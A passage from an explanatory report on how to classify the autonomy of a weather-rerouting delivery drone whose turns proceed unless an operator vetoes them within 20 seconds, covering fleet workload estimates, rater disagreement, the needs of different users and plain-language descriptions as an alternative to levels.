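| The operator loses the weather map and its settings | 6 | A5, B5, C3, D4 | Exception | On | Between 4 and 5 |
| The operator oversees 12 drones | 6 | No change, unless 20 seconds is no longer adequate | Exception | On | Between 4 and 5 |

If silence means "hold", the veto becomes an approval, and its classification changes in every scheme, even if the drone's planner, map and countdown stay the same. While it waits in the air, a drone with rotors uses up its battery by hovering, and one with wings has to circle. The company can therefore use approval safely only if the drone has somewhere to wait and enough power to do so.

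Cutting the time to two seconds makes the veto almost useless. Two seconds is not "adequate", so the operator is in effect only informed, but only the stage profile changes to reflect this. Removing the weather map also leaves most of the labels unchanged, even though the operator keeps the same legal authority with no basis for using it. TRL's rule about passing on information would make this arrangement invalid.

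The right label can also depend on which supervisor it describes. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, describes in its *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) a system in which airspace users need central clearance for every change they make. The group wants to move towards management by exception. Until that happens, a drone under air traffic control could have two supervisors for the same turn. Its operator would supervise by exception, because the operator needs to act only to stop the turn, and the air traffic controller would supervise by consent, because the drone must wait for clearance. A company that writes "management by exception" in its manual should specify which supervisor it means.

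### One operator and many drones

JARUS expects that one operator may manage a fleet instead of a single aircraft. Suppose each drone proposes a new route every 10 minutes on average, and the operator needs the full 20 seconds to review it. With 12 drones, the reviews take 12 × 20 = 240 seconds out of every 600, or 40% of the operator's time. With 30 drones, they take all of the operator's time, even though each drone is still at level 6.

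The average understates the problem, because requests can overlap. If a second drone asks for a review just after the first, its countdown ends before the operator can spend 20 seconds on it. Suppose requests arrive at random and the operator always finishes one review before looking at the next request. With 12 drones, an average of 0.4 more requests arrive during each review. For every request that gets a full review, 0.4 do not, so about 29% (0.4/1.4) of the new routes go ahead without a full review.

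| Drones per operator | Time needed to review every route | Routes flown without a full review | Level of each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 17% | 6 |
| 12 | 40% | 29% | 6 |
| 30 | 100% | 50% | 6 |

Bad weather makes this worse because drones approaching the same storm send their requests close together. The operator is then busiest when a bad route is most likely to matter. If all 12 drones send requests at once, the operator can review one route, and the other 11 drones turn without a full review.

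Changing the mode from exception to consent replaces unreviewed routes with delays, because each drone holds until the operator approves its turn. With 12 simultaneous requests, the last drone waits four minutes for an answer. With 30 drones, the operator has no spare time, so any backlog would remain until the weather improved or someone came to help.

### What happens when other people classify the drone?

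Suppose the company asks five of its staff to classify the original drone. All five choose "exception". With the stage profile, three choose C3 and two choose C4. The three explain that they pictured an operator with one drone, while the other two pictured an operator with 12 and thought 20 seconds was too short.

The company could amend the definition instead of discarding it. For example, it could call the time adequate if operators with a normal number of drones complete at least 95% of their reviews before the countdown ends. Staff would then judge adequacy by measurement instead of opinion. A fleet of 12 would fail this standard, since only 71% of routes get a full review. The company would have to give operators more time, reduce the number of drones or accept that the drone is at C4.

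This step is easy to replace with a weaker one, such as asking people whether a scheme is clear and useful. Browne, Walker and colleagues (2022) report in *A Taxonomy for Connected Autonomous Plant* that people from 32 organisations, including manufacturers, site managers and machine operators, reviewed the construction scheme at workshops. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 4 for being easy to understand and 3.9 for usefulness. These scores are encouraging, but the participants had just heard a presentation with worked examples, and people who find a scheme clear may still assign different levels to the same excavator. TRL calls the scheme a "public beta version" and asks its intended users to try it out.

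### Different users need different answers

Huang, Messina and colleagues argue in *Autonomy Measures for Robots* that definitions and measures of autonomy have to cover many dimensions and serve many audiences. One label is unlikely to do both, because four people with different decisions to make would reasonably choose four different descriptions of the drone.

| User | Decision | Pair to tell apart | Best choice | Reason |
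|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to let the company fly 12 drones per operator | One drone per operator, and 12 | Consent or exception, with written limits on veto time and drones per operator | An inspector can check each item, and the level is 6 in both cases |
| Designer | What to display during the 20 seconds | A drone with the weather map, and one without | A stage profile, followed by a detailed analysis of what the operator needs | The profile shows where the operator loses information, but not how to fix it |
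| Incident investigator | Why a drone flew a dangerous route | An operator who agreed with the route, and one who was reviewing another drone | A timeline in words | Both cases have the same labels, because the drone received no veto |
| Experimenter | Whether operators catch more bad routes when silence means "hold" | Two drones that differ only in what silence means | Levels 5 and 6, or consent and exception | The labels isolate the one feature that the experiment changes |

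The regulator needs limits as well as a mode because the mode doesn't show whether the operator can do the job. It also has to know who must act on each limit. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) assesses what the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulators have to do at each level of automation. For the drone, the manufacturer might have to prove that the countdown works, while the company employing the operator has to limit the size of the fleet.

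A designer who shares Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about levels could start without them. But the stage profile takes little work here, and it makes the missing map easier to notice, which someone thinking only about authority could overlook.

Levels are least useful to the investigator, because they describe the arrangement that designers intended, and an accident often involves a departure from it. The investigator needs to know when the message appeared, what else was on the screen and what the operator was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson's three types of automation failure could help sort the findings. For example, if 11 countdowns ran out while the operator looked at a twelfth drone, that would be a breakdown in interaction.

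The experimenter has to keep everything else the same. If the "hold" version also had a larger map or a longer countdown, a difference in missed routes could come from either feature. An experimenter who wants to compare the results with earlier studies has another reason to report the ten-level numbers, even if the two modes are enough for the experiment.

### When to combine schemes

Combining two schemes makes sense when the decision depends on two properties that can change separately. The regulator's decision depends on what the drone does if its operator doesn't respond and on how many drones each operator has, so one label cannot cover both. The second label should distinguish at least two systems that the first groups together. Adding "on the loop" to "management by exception", for example, gives the regulator no new information about this drone.

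Even a detailed profile may need a description of the operating conditions alongside it. One of the examples in TRL's scheme is a compactor, a machine that rolls soil flat, at levels 1, 2, 3 and 3 for the four stages. The drone has the same profile if its planner predicts the storm's movement but doesn't learn from experience. The profile describes how each machine shares its work with a person, but a site manager would probably not treat the two alike, because the compactor works on a fenced site at walking pace and the drone flies over a city.

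The two layers that Kim and colleagues suggested for cars, one for experts and one for the public, have a precedent in European air traffic control. Planners there had the detailed SESAR matrix, but their 2020 master plan included a six-level summary for readers who were not experts in automation. According to TRL, the summary combined the matrix with ideas from the driving levels. Such a pair works best with a fixed rule for converting one into the other, because otherwise a manufacturer could quote whichever version made its product look better.

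### When to describe the arrangement in words

Some arrangements are easier to describe than to classify. In *Autonomy and Automation*, a paper for an international panel on remotely piloted aircraft, Shively (2017) recommended describing automation by the specific system and task, the context in which it works and any other relevant dimensions. Shively also proposed developing levels, so the two approaches can be used together.

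Words are the better choice when there are only a few systems, when the important facts are times and numbers, or when people still disagree about the labels after someone has clarified them. The drone meets the second condition, and a short description covers most of what the five schemes leave out:

*When the drone detects bad weather, it selects a new route and displays it on a weather map. It flies that route after 20 seconds unless the operator vetoes it. After a veto, it hovers for up to five minutes and then returns to the clinic. If the radio link fails, it returns immediately. One operator oversees no more than six drones.*

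Writers who describe a system freely may each leave out something different. A standard set of questions can prevent this. Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* includes several that suit the drone: does the automation inform the pilot after making a change or wait for approval, does it disclose the reason, and does the pilot take control by overriding the system or by disengaging it? The company could add its own questions about veto time, fleet size and lost radio contact.

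Written descriptions become impractical for large numbers of systems. A regulator with 10,000 registered drones cannot read a paragraph about each one to find those that treat the operator's silence as consent. It could instead turn the questions into a form with fixed answers, such as "proceeds" or "holds" for silence and a number for the veto time. The regulator could then search for every drone that proceeds after less than 30 seconds and whose operator has more than six aircraft, without needing agreement on how autonomous those drones are.
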